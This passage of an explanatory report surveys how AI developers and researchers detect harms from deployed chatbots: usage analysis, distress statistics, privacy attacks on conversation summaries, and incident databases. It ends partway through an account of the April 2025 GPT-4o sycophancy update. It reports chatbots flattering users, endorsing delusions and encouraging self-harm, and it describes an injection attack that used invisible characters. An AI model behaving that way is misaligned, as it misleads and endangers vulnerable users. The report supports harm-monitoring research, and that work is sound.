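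Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has begun to let outsiders choose the questions. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) reported in August, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. They saw only descriptions and counts of grouped conversations. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy and a few other matters but could not suppress a finding because it was embarrassing. The Stanford team found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such tasks themselves.

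The pilot also showed that results depend heavily on how a researcher words a question. Nobody can read the conversations to check the answers. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's data, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company withheld all the results of one Oxford question because its wording had probably distorted them.

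According to the appendix, the tool tends to exaggerate harm. If a model has to name a fault in every conversation, it will report even trivial ones. The instructions for naming groups also favour names that state a harm clearly, so the tool may label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. The 94% accuracy figure applies only to topics, because Anthropic had not tested how well the tool judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotions.

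Anthropic advises researchers to use open-ended groups to learn what kinds of problem exist, and a classifier with fixed categories to count them. OpenAI's published research on ChatGPT use relies on fixed categories. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), OpenAI removes personal details, sorts conversations with five classifiers with up to 333 labels each, and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Fixed labels reduce the ways private text can leak, but they don't include a specific label for a new kind of harm.

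Outside access is also slow. The pilot's partnerships began in February 2026, and Anthropic published the first results in August. A harm introduced by a February update could have affected users for six months by then. Anthropic's own staff can work faster, and when the tool detects violations of the company's rules, they routinely report them to its Safeguards team.

### How many users show signs of distress

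In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of three kinds of trouble. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, using OpenAI's figure of more than 800 million weekly users. The last column shows the same conversion for all three.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
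| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because a person who sends a hundred messages in a week counts even if only one of them shows signs. For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

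OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in method can shift the figures considerably. If the method wrongly counted one user in 5,000 as showing signs of psychosis or mania, that error would account for 160,000 of the 560,000 people. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were rating ChatGPT's replies, so this figure does not measure how reliably anyone can recognise psychosis from a conversation.

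The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users were probably ill before they used it, and some may have received good advice from it. To look for an effect, OpenAI would need to know what happened to these people and to similar people who did not use ChatGPT.

Measurements of a model's behaviour vary with the method. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% in real use. Clinicians rating replies to difficult cases found 39% fewer undesirable ones. On an automated test, undesirable replies fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The figures differ partly because the clinicians compared the update with the older GPT-4o, while the other two figures compare it with an earlier version of GPT-5.

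OpenAI's May 2026 account of safety summaries gives test results but no new estimate of how many users are in distress. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion. If the 2025 rate still held, about 700,000 users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, but the model and its users have changed since then.

Anthropic's paper *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for their potential to give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Anthropic illustrates the ratings with a user who fears they have a rare disease because of some common symptoms. The potential for distorted beliefs is "none" if Claude says that many conditions share those symptoms and recommends a doctor, and "severe" if Claude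 simply confirms the diagnosis.

The Decoder reports that about one in 1,300 conversations in the study, or about 1,150 in total, showed severe potential for distorted beliefs. The rate was one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder forms were more common, at one in 50 to one in 70.

These rates are more useful than OpenAI's for detecting delusional spirals because they reflect what the model did as well as the user's condition. The two sets of figures are not comparable, since Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and OpenAI counted users per week. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm because they usually could not see what users went on to believe or do. A few users did describe the consequences, including some who regretted sending messages that Claude had written.

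Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly after May 2025, although a change in who was submitting ratings could explain that. These conversations received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that judged its product by user ratings could therefore mistake a growing harm for an improvement.

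### Measuring the model's replies

If developers monitor only what the model writes, they don't have to guess whether a user is ill. Microsoft researchers tested this approach in November 2026 in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. They chose eight behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm. In four, the model claims to have consciousness, human experiences, a body or emotions. In the other four, it asks for attention as though it had emotional needs, presents itself as a substitute for people, promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence, or helps violate someone else's privacy.

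The researchers collected 47,062 chatbot replies to prompts designed to provoke these behaviours. A large model judged each reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority decided the label. A human annotator checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier for each behaviour to pass likely cases to the large model. The system flagged a case only if both agreed.

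| Method | Share of flags that were right | Share of cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier alone | 76% | 74% |
| Large model alone | 80% | 78% |
| Both in sequence | 86% | 76% |

Using the simple classifier and the large model together gave the most reliable flags and missed only slightly more cases than the large model alone. In a sample of 10,066 WildChat replies, checking every reply for eight behaviours would have required about 80,500 judgments by the large model. The simple classifier saved most of that computing by reducing the number of judgments by 97.1%, to about 2,300.

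On WildChat, the combined system flagged 1.5% of replies and the large model alone flagged 0.4%, even though the combined system is supposed to flag only replies that the large model confirms. Random variation in the large model's answers could explain a small difference, but probably not one this large.

The flags also tend to come in runs. In 705 conversations from the DelusionEval data, a model that had just asked for attention to meet its own supposed needs was 7.3 times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply. For claims of emotion, the factor was 3.6. A developer could therefore ignore an isolated flag and look into a conversation with twenty flags. Nobody has yet shown that such runs predict harm, and the researchers say showing this would require following users over time.

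The list also omits endorsing a false belief, the behaviour at the centre of a delusional spiral. A chatbot could tell the user with the law of physics that a Nobel Prize is certain without showing any of the eight behaviours. The researchers chose behaviours that they could define narrowly and recognise in a single reply, but recognising that a chatbot has endorsed a false belief often requires facts that aren't in the reply.

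Fiction also causes errors. On conversations from Replika, a companion app, the combined system's flags were right about 76% of the time. The large model alone flagged more than a quarter of the replies for claiming a body, and 77% of those flagged replies contained role-play actions between asterisks. A user who asked for a romantic scene may know that a hug in it is imaginary, but the text given to the classifier is the same whether or not the user knows this.

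### What usage analysis costs in privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a summary of many conversations can still reveal private details from one of them. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations, which were then summarised in groups. When the summaries quoted users, planted strings leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Mehta then dropped groups with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted text that looked like personal details, which stopped the leaks but removed 41% of the groups. The deletion rules included patterns matching the planted strings, so the result is little evidence of how well these measures protect details that nobody expected.

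Clio's summaries are not supposed to quote users. Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of it by planting conversations meant to extract what another person had written. The targets were synthetic medical chats, and the attacker already knew the person's age, gender and at least one symptom. In the worst case, with Qwen models running the software on about 1,000 chats, the attacker recovered the illness from 65% of the targets and was almost always right. With Claude models and 100,000 chats, the attacker recovered it from 2%, despite knowing five symptoms.

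Clio's automated privacy check performed badly. It rejected none of the 163 groups whose summaries revealed an illness. Its rationale was often that age, gender and a common disease identify nobody. That is true of each detail alone, but the three together may identify someone.

Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical because an attacker would not know in advance which weeks a study would cover or what its questions would be, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from an enormous number of others. It also gave its pilot results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying and failing to identify users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test planted conversations, and that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know more about a study than a stranger would. At the sample sizes Anthropic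 uses, the danger to any one user is probably small. But the automated check is clearly unreliable, so users' privacy depends heavily on the staff who read every group description before Anthropic shares it.

Removing names from the conversations offers limited privacy protection, because a model can still infer some personal details from the text. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated. After deleting messages in which users described themselves, they asked a model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, where 1 is perfect.

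The model's errors in guessing gender and age followed stereotypes. It mistook half of the women for men, often because they discussed technical subjects, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. If developers guessed users' ages from their conversations to check whether a harm is concentrated in one age group, they would intrude on users' privacy and might still put many of them in the wrong group.

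Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. It adds random noise to the results so that including or removing any one conversation changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Some versions allow a tiny chance of exceeding this limit. *Urania* (2025) applies this to a tool like Clio. The software adds noise when it forms groups and selects keywords, and a model then writes each group's description from the keywords.

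*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. The total ε was at most 0.04. Since e^0.04 is about 1.04, one conversation could change the probability of any result by no more than about 4%. Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania with ε set to 25, which allows that probability to change by a factor of about 70 billion and so guarantees almost no privacy. Even the small amount of noise added at that setting reduced the share of correct guesses from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models.

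The guarantee protects individual conversations rather than people, so it is weaker for heavy users. If the data included 100 of one person's conversations, the factor for that person at an ε of 0.04 would be e^4, or about 55. The noise can also hide small groups from anyone looking for harm. With the simplest method, a count released at an ε of 0.04 would be off by about 25 on average, which hardly affects a group of 10,000 but could obscure a group of 50.

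Differential privacy ensures that removing any one conversation barely changes a result, so the result cannot alert anyone to a single alarming case. Developers can use it to publish broad patterns, but they need another way to catch individual cases, such as letting a few trained staff read flagged conversations under strict rules. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* suggests that developers using its detector test it on synthetic and public data instead of routinely reading users' chats, encrypt the flags, delete them when no longer needed, and never treat a flag as evidence about a particular person.

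Privacy rules can also make it harder to detect harms that develop slowly. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only one conversation at a time, so they could not see someone becoming more isolated over thirty chats. Linking those chats would make the harm easier to find but would also create a much more revealing record of the person. OpenAI's safety summaries are a compromise, since they carry a few facts forward for a limited time. Analysts could go further by linking records only for volunteers, although people experiencing a delusion may be unlikely to volunteer.

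### What the records leave out

Both companies' published studies focus on individual customers. Tamkin and colleagues excluded Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, companies that build products on its models, and customers whose contracts prevent it from keeping their data. The 2026 pilot also excluded business customers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans. A hospital's note-writing assistant or a companion app built on one of these models would not appear in these results.

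The developer cannot periodically analyze the use of downloaded models, or use by customers whose data it does not keep, so the deployer has to do the monitoring. A small deployer may have no analysts and too few conversations to notice a rare harm. The developer could supply the detection software and ask for counts of what it detects, but it would have to rely on the deployer to run it.

Usage records also rarely show what happens offline. When the user with the law of physics stops writing, they may have lost interest, switched to another chatbot or gone into hospital, and the record looks the same in each case. Developers can find out more by recruiting people and asking them. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, paired an analysis of usage with a randomised trial. A trial can measure loneliness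 or dependence directly, and random assignment helps separate the chatbot's effect from the reasons people use it. But trials are too small to detect rare outcomes. If psychosis begins in 25 of every 100,000 people a year, a month-long trial of 1,000 people would have an average of 0.02 cases, so a developer is more likely to learn of one from a relative or a doctor.

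## Reports from users, workers, clinicians and the press

Relatives and doctors can report what happened to someone offline, but people also notice many faults inside a product that its automated monitors miss. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers reported 38.3% of them, and automated monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7% of incidents.

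Part of the difference arose because the services were new. Almost half were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of their monitors from ones for ordinary software. Such monitors track measures such as response times and error rates, so they can miss a nonsensical reply that arrives on time. Bad output, including failures of the filters meant to block harmful content, accounted for 14.5% of the high-severity incidents, and Chen and colleagues say it was often users who reported it.

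The other high-severity incidents were slow services and failed deployments, so 38.3% is not the share of harms that people report. Monitoring has probably also improved since early 2024. But the monitors handled poorly the kind of faults most likely to hurt someone. People also raised fewer false alarms than the monitors (6.6% against 11.0%). Their reports took longer to resolve, partly because a monitor's alert often identifies the failing service, while a customer can only describe a symptom. Engineers passed 14.3% of people's reports to another team, compared with 9.3% of the monitors' alerts.

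### Where reports come from

A complaint button inside the product is usually the quickest channel, and it can attach the conversation and the model's version to the complaint. But the user has to recognise that something is wrong. In Anthropic's study of distorted beliefs, users gave the troubling conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A parent who sees a teenager losing touch with reality can't use the button, because the account belongs to the teenager.

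Complaint totals are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, uses counts of notices sent to online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Several users may report the same incident, and the published figures don't show which notices led to action.

In flaw disclosure, an outside researcher who finds a repeatable fault tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the fault before publishing. The practice comes from computer security and suits faults that a short demonstration can prove. Chen and colleagues describe one such fault at Microsoft. An attacker could hide instructions in a user's request by using characters that are invisible on screen but readable by a model. Engineers fixed this by deleting those characters before requests reached the model.

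Delusional spirals are much harder to report in this way. Demonstrating one may take hundreds of messages and fail on the second try, and the company may regard an overly agreeable model as a matter of style. Companies also have a legal reason to prefer reports about security. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, observes that companies already work together on security flaws, whereas product liability makes it politically difficult to collect data on accidents. A company needs a list of its product's failures to improve the product, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use the same list in a lawsuit. McGregor suggests that governments collect failures from their own AI systems, because they deploy so many. Government staff could then report a bad output to an employer that did not build the model.

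Clinicians see outcomes that developers can't. A doctor can examine the patient, rule out other causes and publish a description of a single case. One case doesn't show how common a harm is, but other doctors can learn from it what to ask about, and several similar cases can be used to write a case definition. A doctor's report of eight patients started the popcorn-factory investigation. Unless the patient shares the conversation, however, the doctor can establish that the patient became ill while using a chatbot, but not what the chatbot wrote.

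Lawsuits are slow, but a court can order a company to hand over conversations and internal documents that nobody else could obtain. Several families have sued over the suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots over thousands of messages. They allege that the products lacked adequate safeguards. A complaint gives one side's account, and the case may settle before a court tests it. Mengesha and colleagues cite a news report that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers. People rarely sue over small losses, so a fault that costs a million users $20 each may never reach a court.

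An insurer can compare claims from many customers, as State Farm's analyst did with Firestone tyres. A company that insures hospitals against malpractice might notice that several claims involve the same note-writing assistant, provided that the claim form asks which AI system the hospital used. Such records could also be pooled, as they are in cybersecurity, where Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches using anonymised cases from insurers, police forces and forensic firms. Pooled figures can be unreliable, however. From one report to the next, Verizon's count of breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while its count for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and changes in who contributed cases.

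Journalists can find people who don't know one another, compare their stories and publish without first estimating how common the problem is. They documented delusional spirals before anyone had a test for them. They are also the main source for public records of AI harm, because companies volunteer so little information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that companies must make to the US securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings had mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. The law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to a reasonable investor, and a harm to society may never cost the company anything.

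### How two databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and held 6,173 reports by May 2026. Anyone can submit a report, which is usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set three conditions for an incident:

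- The source describes a specific event, so an editor can say what happened and to whom.
- The harm probably would not have occurred in much the same way without the AI system.
- Someone or something suffered harm, or nearly did.

A near harm counts as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is an incident if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down. A wrong answer that nobody relied on is usually an "issue", which the database records separately.

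The second condition is hard to assess for a new harm. When delusional spirals first appeared, an editor would have had to judge whether a person would have become psychotic without the chatbot, and few journalists or doctors could have answered that. The editors do not require proof and record allegations as allegations, but someone must already suspect the chatbot before there is an allegation to record.

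The other large collection comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and it relies on software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day. One language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The models then classify each article separately, and the event's label changes if most of its articles are classified differently. Finally, a model compares the new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to determine whether to merge them.

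| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Public submissions, mostly news articles | News articles from a commercial service |
| Who classifies entries | Human editors, with some help from software | Language models |
| A scam that a bank employee stops | Incident | Hazard |
| Size in mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Typical counting problem | One entry may cover thousands of cases | One case may produce several entries |

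The duplicates arise because the OECD monitor collects articles about an event for only four days. Coverage of a lawsuit or long investigation that appears months later is likely to be entered as a separate event. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether each entry described real harm, combined duplicates, and assigned any incident that also appeared in two other databases to those databases. By September 2026 they had 6,129 incidents left from the monitor, a third fewer than it had listed a few months earlier.

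Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count a failure as one incident or many when it recurs or spreads from one model to many people. Generative models usually fail this way. If a faulty update causes a model to give the same dangerous advice to 5,000 people, that could reasonably count as one incident or 5,000.

### Which harms reach the databases

An event has to pass six filters before it appears in a public database. Someone must notice the harm, connect it with AI, record it and give the record to somebody who will report it. The report must then reach the database and be accepted as within its scope. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the losses compound. If half the cases reaching each filter passed it, only about 1.6% would appear in the database.

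Mengesha and colleagues contrast two cases. A shocking reply from an American chatbot that spreads on social media has a good chance of passing. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is much less likely to pass, because the loss to each person is small, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that their database probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. It also depends on a small group of contributors, since 123 named people made 84% of all submissions. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that the most frequent contributors were current or former editors of the database.

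Incident databases are especially likely to miss slow harms because they record events. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, even requires the event to be "sudden". *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) gives the gradual loss of critical thinking as an example of a harm that is unlikely to appear in such databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says the same of emotional dependence. It also notes that every account came from a journalist, lawyer, regulator or company, and none from a child.

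Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check news-based counts against better data, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the database includes crashes outside California and the state collects reports of collisions too minor to make the news. Even so, a regulator with only the news-based counts would have missed several large changes in the number of collisions, including one in 2023.

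These biases matter less for finding a new harm than for measuring one. A single well-documented article can be enough to start an investigation, even if it covers only one of a thousand similar cases. But Richards and colleagues found the database of limited use for the investigation itself, because news articles rarely explain the technical cause. The database's editors have tried to fill this gap by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents since early 2023 had one.

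### Why a rising count can mislead

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October, according to AI Incident Database figures reported in TIME (Booth, 2026). More attention, more use and more harm per use could each produce such a rise. The OECD says that incidents in its monitor have fallen as a share of all AI news. This suggests that growing coverage of AI explains much of the increase, but it doesn't show that AI has become safer, since more articles about AI stocks would also reduce the share.

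Attention also distorts the counts by an amount that changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that public interest in AI first inflates the number of reported incidents, but that journalists may stop covering each failure as AI becomes routine. The count could then fall while the harm grows. Interest also moves between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some gain visibility while others lose it.

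The databases can also influence the news they count. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". According to Abraham and colleagues, the Guardian ran a headline four days later citing a "study" that found such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. The OECD monitor sometimes records news like this, about a general pattern rather than a particular victim, as an incident.

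Adjusting incident counts for attention and use can considerably change when an increase appears to begin. In Abraham and colleagues' data, deepfake incidents surged in 2023. After they adjusted for internet searches about deepfakes and for the popularity of deepfake software, the increase appeared to begin in March 2022. They found this in retrospect, and the popularity of software is a rough measure of its use, so it is unclear whether anyone could have detected the change at the time.

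### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that estimates harm and exposure separately. The analyst first writes a question with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (what to count) and the timeframe. In one case, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

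The answer depends on how the question is worded. A question about teenagers, or about deaths instead of conversations, would need different data, which might show a different trend.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two successive periods, using the best available evidence:

1. a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports;
2. a combination of partial sources, with incident databases supplying a minimum for the harm;
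3. a plausible range from experts;
4. no estimate, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

Harm per use is harm divided by exposure. The trends in harm per use and exposure determine which of four trajectories the question falls into, unless the evidence is too weak to tell.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
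| Harm per use falling | Mitigating: safeguards may be working, so keep monitoring | Receding: continue the current approach |

### The case of chatbots and self-harm

No public source counts the conversations in question, so Mengesha and colleagues combined partial ones. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18% were in the United States, and scaled the figure up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. For January 2024 this gives:

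140 million × 18% / 75% ≈ 34 million weekly US users

They filled in missing months by assuming steady growth, which gave an estimate of 243 million for December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To estimate how often the chatbots failed, they used OpenAI's test results for successive versions of ChatGPT, which implied that about 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

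| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations in which the chatbot failed | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Failures per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The chatbots became safer per conversation, but use tripled, so total failures still grew by about two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the case as "mitigating" and warn that a case can have this label even when the harm is large and growing.

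The annual totals do not show, however, that failures fell late in 2025. On the same assumptions, December 2025 had about 1.6 million relevant conversations and a failure rate of 8%, or roughly 130,000 failures. By then, even the total number of failures was below the 2024 monthly average of 200,000. Most of the failures in 2025 would have occurred before August. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect changes within a period. A team trying to detect a harm early would need monthly figures, because a new harm that began in November would barely affect the annual total.

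The estimate depends on several questionable assumptions. It applies OpenAI's October 2025 figure of 0.15% to every month since January 2024, so the estimated growth in conversations comes entirely from growth in users and would not reflect any change in how often people in crisis turn to chatbots. The figure also counts people rather than conversations, and it covers explicit planning or intent, which is narrower than seeking support about suicidal thoughts.

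OpenAI tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations, so the failure rates in ordinary ones are probably lower. If ChatGPT handled typical requests for support better than the test cases, the true number of failures could be far below 4 million. The downward trend is more believable than the totals, as long as the new versions improved on both easy and difficult conversations.

Applying one company's rates to all chatbots is a further weakness, particularly as OpenAI's share of use was falling. A rough check shows how much this could matter. Suppose that ChatGPT had 65% of the conversations in 2025 and that its rivals did not improve at all, so their failure rate stayed at 60%:

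65% × 33% + 35% × 60% ≈ 43%

The rate still falls from 60%, but there are now about 5.1 million failures, more than twice as many as in 2024. The average could also fall while the problem gets worse among teenagers, who are involved in most of the widely reported suicides. Many teenagers use companion apps that play characters and tend to agree with the user. Character.AI, the largest, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025.

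To express their uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values within those limits and classified each result. "Mitigating" received 58.6% of the weight, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The limits were rough judgments, so the decimals mean little, and the weights don't account for the possibility that all of OpenAI's figures are misleading in the same direction. Readers can fairly treat the result as moderate evidence that chatbots improved.

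The same method gives a firmer answer when companies have to report incidents. US regulators received 537 reports of incidents involving self-driving cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. Incidents per mile fell by about 42%, and the method assigned 91% of the weight to "mitigating".

### A few cases against millions of failures

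The incident databases contain very little about self-harm. In the AI Incident Database, two matching entries from 2024 and six from 2025 describe individual people. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries from 2024 and 77 from 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The databases record cases in which someone was hurt and a journalist wrote about it. The estimate of millions of failures counts conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, and most of those probably led to no traceable injury. The gap between that estimate and the handful of recorded cases therefore doesn't imply that the databases miss nearly everything.

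Individual cases tripled in both databases, while estimated failures per conversation fell by almost half. The rise in cases therefore may not mean that chatbots became more dangerous. With so few cases, chance alone could explain it, and publicity about the first lawsuits may have led journalists to look for more.

The AI Incident Database's total for 2025 rises to at least 10,000 cases when entries about general patterns are included. Mengesha and colleagues regard this rise as consistent with their estimate. But two entries account for nearly all of that total, and one of them is based on OpenAI's statement about suicidal users, which the estimate also relies on. The databases therefore provide little independent confirmation of the estimate.

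Mengesha and colleagues could not use the method to classify deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies, because attackers don't publish how often they try and victims may not report failed attempts. They suggest that failing to classify a harm is still useful because it identifies data that someone should collect.

They also state that their method will not identify new ways in which AI causes harm. The analyst has to name the risk event before estimating anything. In 2024 an analyst could have written a question about chatbots and suicide, because news stories had already described such deaths. An analyst could write a question about delusional spirals only after somebody had reported a case.

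## Finding harms that nobody has defined

Counting a harm requires a case definition, and nobody has written one for a novel harm. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

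Such conversations were probably common enough to find. If possible signs of psychosis or mania were as frequent that spring as when OpenAI measured them in the autumn, a random sample of 100,000 messages would have included about ten that showed them. But someone had to suspect that these conversations mattered before asking software to look for them.

### Searching without a definition

Open-ended grouping of conversations, as in Anthropic's Clio, can reveal an unexpected topic but may scatter a new kind of failure across many topics. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search at OpenAI that starts from how users react. A reasoning model, which isn't told what faults to expect, reads past conversations to find ones in which the user's mood gets worse. It then considers whether the chatbot did something wrong that might explain the change,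 and quotes its evidence. Software groups the diagnoses to show which faults recur.

In one conversation, a user asked a chatbot for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, in words that could have meant either some cells or whole rows. The chatbot wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user reported losing all their data. The mistake would have been hard to recognise from the reply alone, because the user's next message revealed what they had wanted. In another conversation, the chatbot ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help, which would have looked harmless in any single reply.

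Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour. Worsening mood is therefore useful for choosing which conversations to read, but it is a poor way to find harms that people enjoy. For example, someone in a delusional spiral may be delighted with a chatbot that calls them a genius. Sheahan also tested the method on known differences between models, and it correctly identified GPT-5's cooler tone. This is encouraging, although users had already complained about the tone.

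Comparing two versions of a model also avoids the need to define a harm first, because the old version serves as the standard. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which both versions answer the same prompts. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a difference between them, such as the new version apologising more. A difference found in so few pairs could easily be a coincidence, so the researchers test it on answers that the language model has not seen. They also correct for testing many proposed differences at once, which keeps the expected share of false ones among those they accept to about 5%.

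Outsiders can make such comparisons too, since they need only the models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) finds that language models are good at spotting broad changes, such as a shift in tone, but the results depend on the prompts. Everyday chats, for example, may reveal nothing about how a model has changed in a specialised field. A developer can also compare what happens inside the two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends this for uncovering "unknown unknowns", but only as a first step whose findings other tests must confirm.

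Comparing two versions of a system shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. It also misses any fault that both versions share.

People sometimes notice harms that software misses. An experienced tester may feel uneasy about a model without being able to say why, and a single strange case may make a doctor suspicious, as with sentinel events in occupational medicine. These concerns are not measurements, so a company whose metrics look good can easily overrule them.

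### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. The update it completed on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

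Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they reduced the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

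The update then went through several kinds of review:

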